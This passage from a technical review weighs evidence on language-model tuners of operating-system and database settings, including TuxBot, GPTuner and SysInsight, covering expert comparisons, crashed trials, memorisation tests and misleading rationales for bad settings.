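Liargkovas and colleagues liken the model to a human expert, but they didn't test TuxBot against one. *An Expert in Residence* reports such a test, in which a language model tuned one or two settings of the Linux scheduler and did 2.98% better than the expert overall. The model also beat Bayesian optimisation, by 5% with one setting and 7.1% with two. DAPLab's project page, *LumOS* (2025), describes the expert as a "kernel-savvy human". A 3% lead over what seems to be one person, on at most two settings, is weak support for a claim about expertise in general.

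The model's knowledge, like an operator's, usefully covers how settings work together. But it comes from what people have written about systems in general, some of it out of date, rather than from running a particular system as an operator does.

In *A Case for Agentic Tuning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPTuner on the PostgreSQL database. GPTuner uses a language model to extract ranges for settings from manuals, then runs Bayesian optimisation within them. On small virtual machines, 19% to 32% of its trials crashed or performed very badly. On a server with 192 cores, it roughly halved the throughput of order processing. When the researchers replaced the manuals' advice with ranges they had measured, every trial on the small machines was valid and most of the loss on the large server disappeared.

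In another test, they gave recommended values to a different language-model tuner. Even when the values were correct, the tuner did worse on all three workloads than it did with no advice. They attribute this to the model staying close to the recommended values and considering fewer alternatives. The tuner did best when given measured data and a description of how to find good values.

However, collecting the measured data took about 11,000 benchmark runs on a cluster of 150 virtual machines. An owner who could do that would already have a good test installation. The data also transferred imperfectly, since GPTuner was still 10.6% worse than the defaults on the large server's write-heavy workload.

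### Familiar benchmarks and unfamiliar systems

The model's training data may have included advice about these benchmarks. TailBench dates from 2016, and PostgreSQL and Memcached are among the most widely discussed server programs. *StorageXTuner* (2025) lists language models' existing knowledge of most open-source storage systems as an advantage. TuxBot's example prompt identifies the application only by a process number, which makes direct recall less likely, but the measurements could still contain clues.

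Researchers can test whether a language model is recalling memorised answers by changing the names in a problem. In *LLM-ACES* (2026), a model tried to recover known equations from data. With the original names it soon reached a nearly perfect fit, but with neutral labels such as x₀ and x₁ its error stopped falling much earlier. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that models sometimes reproduced memorised answers to programming tasks, and that disguising the names often stopped this completely.

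A lower score after renaming doesn't prove memorisation, though. *ALIAS* (2026) identifies two other causes: unfamiliar names are harder to work with, and a grader may require names that the model never received. Renaming the settings would also stop TuxBot from using the knowledge it is supposed to use. A better test would keep the settings' names and run software that has never been public. Liargkovas and colleagues report neither test.

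Such a test would also show how well TuxBot works on a company's in-house software. TuxBot has one advantage there: the Linux settings are documented whatever application is running. The in-house application's own settings would be harder to tune, because somebody would have to write descriptions, ranges and checks for them.

Even well-known systems have large gaps in their documentation. Zhang and colleagues found that, of 44 MySQL settings, GPTuner could extract a range narrower than the built-in one for only 20 and a suggested value for only eight. Language models are also biased towards popular settings over important ones that few people write about. SysInsight, which reads the source code, produced a tuning hypothesis for all 44 MySQL settings. The owner of an in-house system usually has its source code, so this approach may work better where documentation is missing.

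Giving the model a larger task can make the results worse. In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng and Zhang (2025) report that a simple language-model agent took 33 minutes and $6 to write a basic Linux scheduler, and that its schedulers often reduced performance. *QiMeng-PerceptOS* (2026) uses a language model to choose among more than 15,000 options for building the Linux kernel. Each trial takes 40 to 70 minutes and may produce a system that won't start, so the trials need a machine that nobody is using.

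### Plausible reasons for bad settings

TuxBot records a short justification with every change, which helps an operator review a session, but a harmful change can still have a sound justification. Each part of MLOS's worst configuration has a good argument in its favour: polling collects packets sooner, light sleep lets a core wake faster, and longer turns waste less time on switching.

PostgreSQL's random_page_cost, which sets the database's estimate of how slow it is to read scattered pages from disk, has the same problem. The default of 4.0 dates from spinning disks, and solid-state drives read scattered pages much faster, which is an obvious reason to lower the setting. Lin and colleagues found that lowering it to 1.0 increased throughput by a factor of 1.4 on a write-heavy workload but reduced throughput by 24% on a read-heavy one.

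SysInsight therefore bases a rule's confidence score on measured results. One rule enlarges MySQL's main data buffer when the database spends more than 16% of its time looking for free space there. This rule's score is 0.87, meaning performance improved in 87% of the recorded cases where SysInsight's conditions held and the buffer grew as the rule prescribes.
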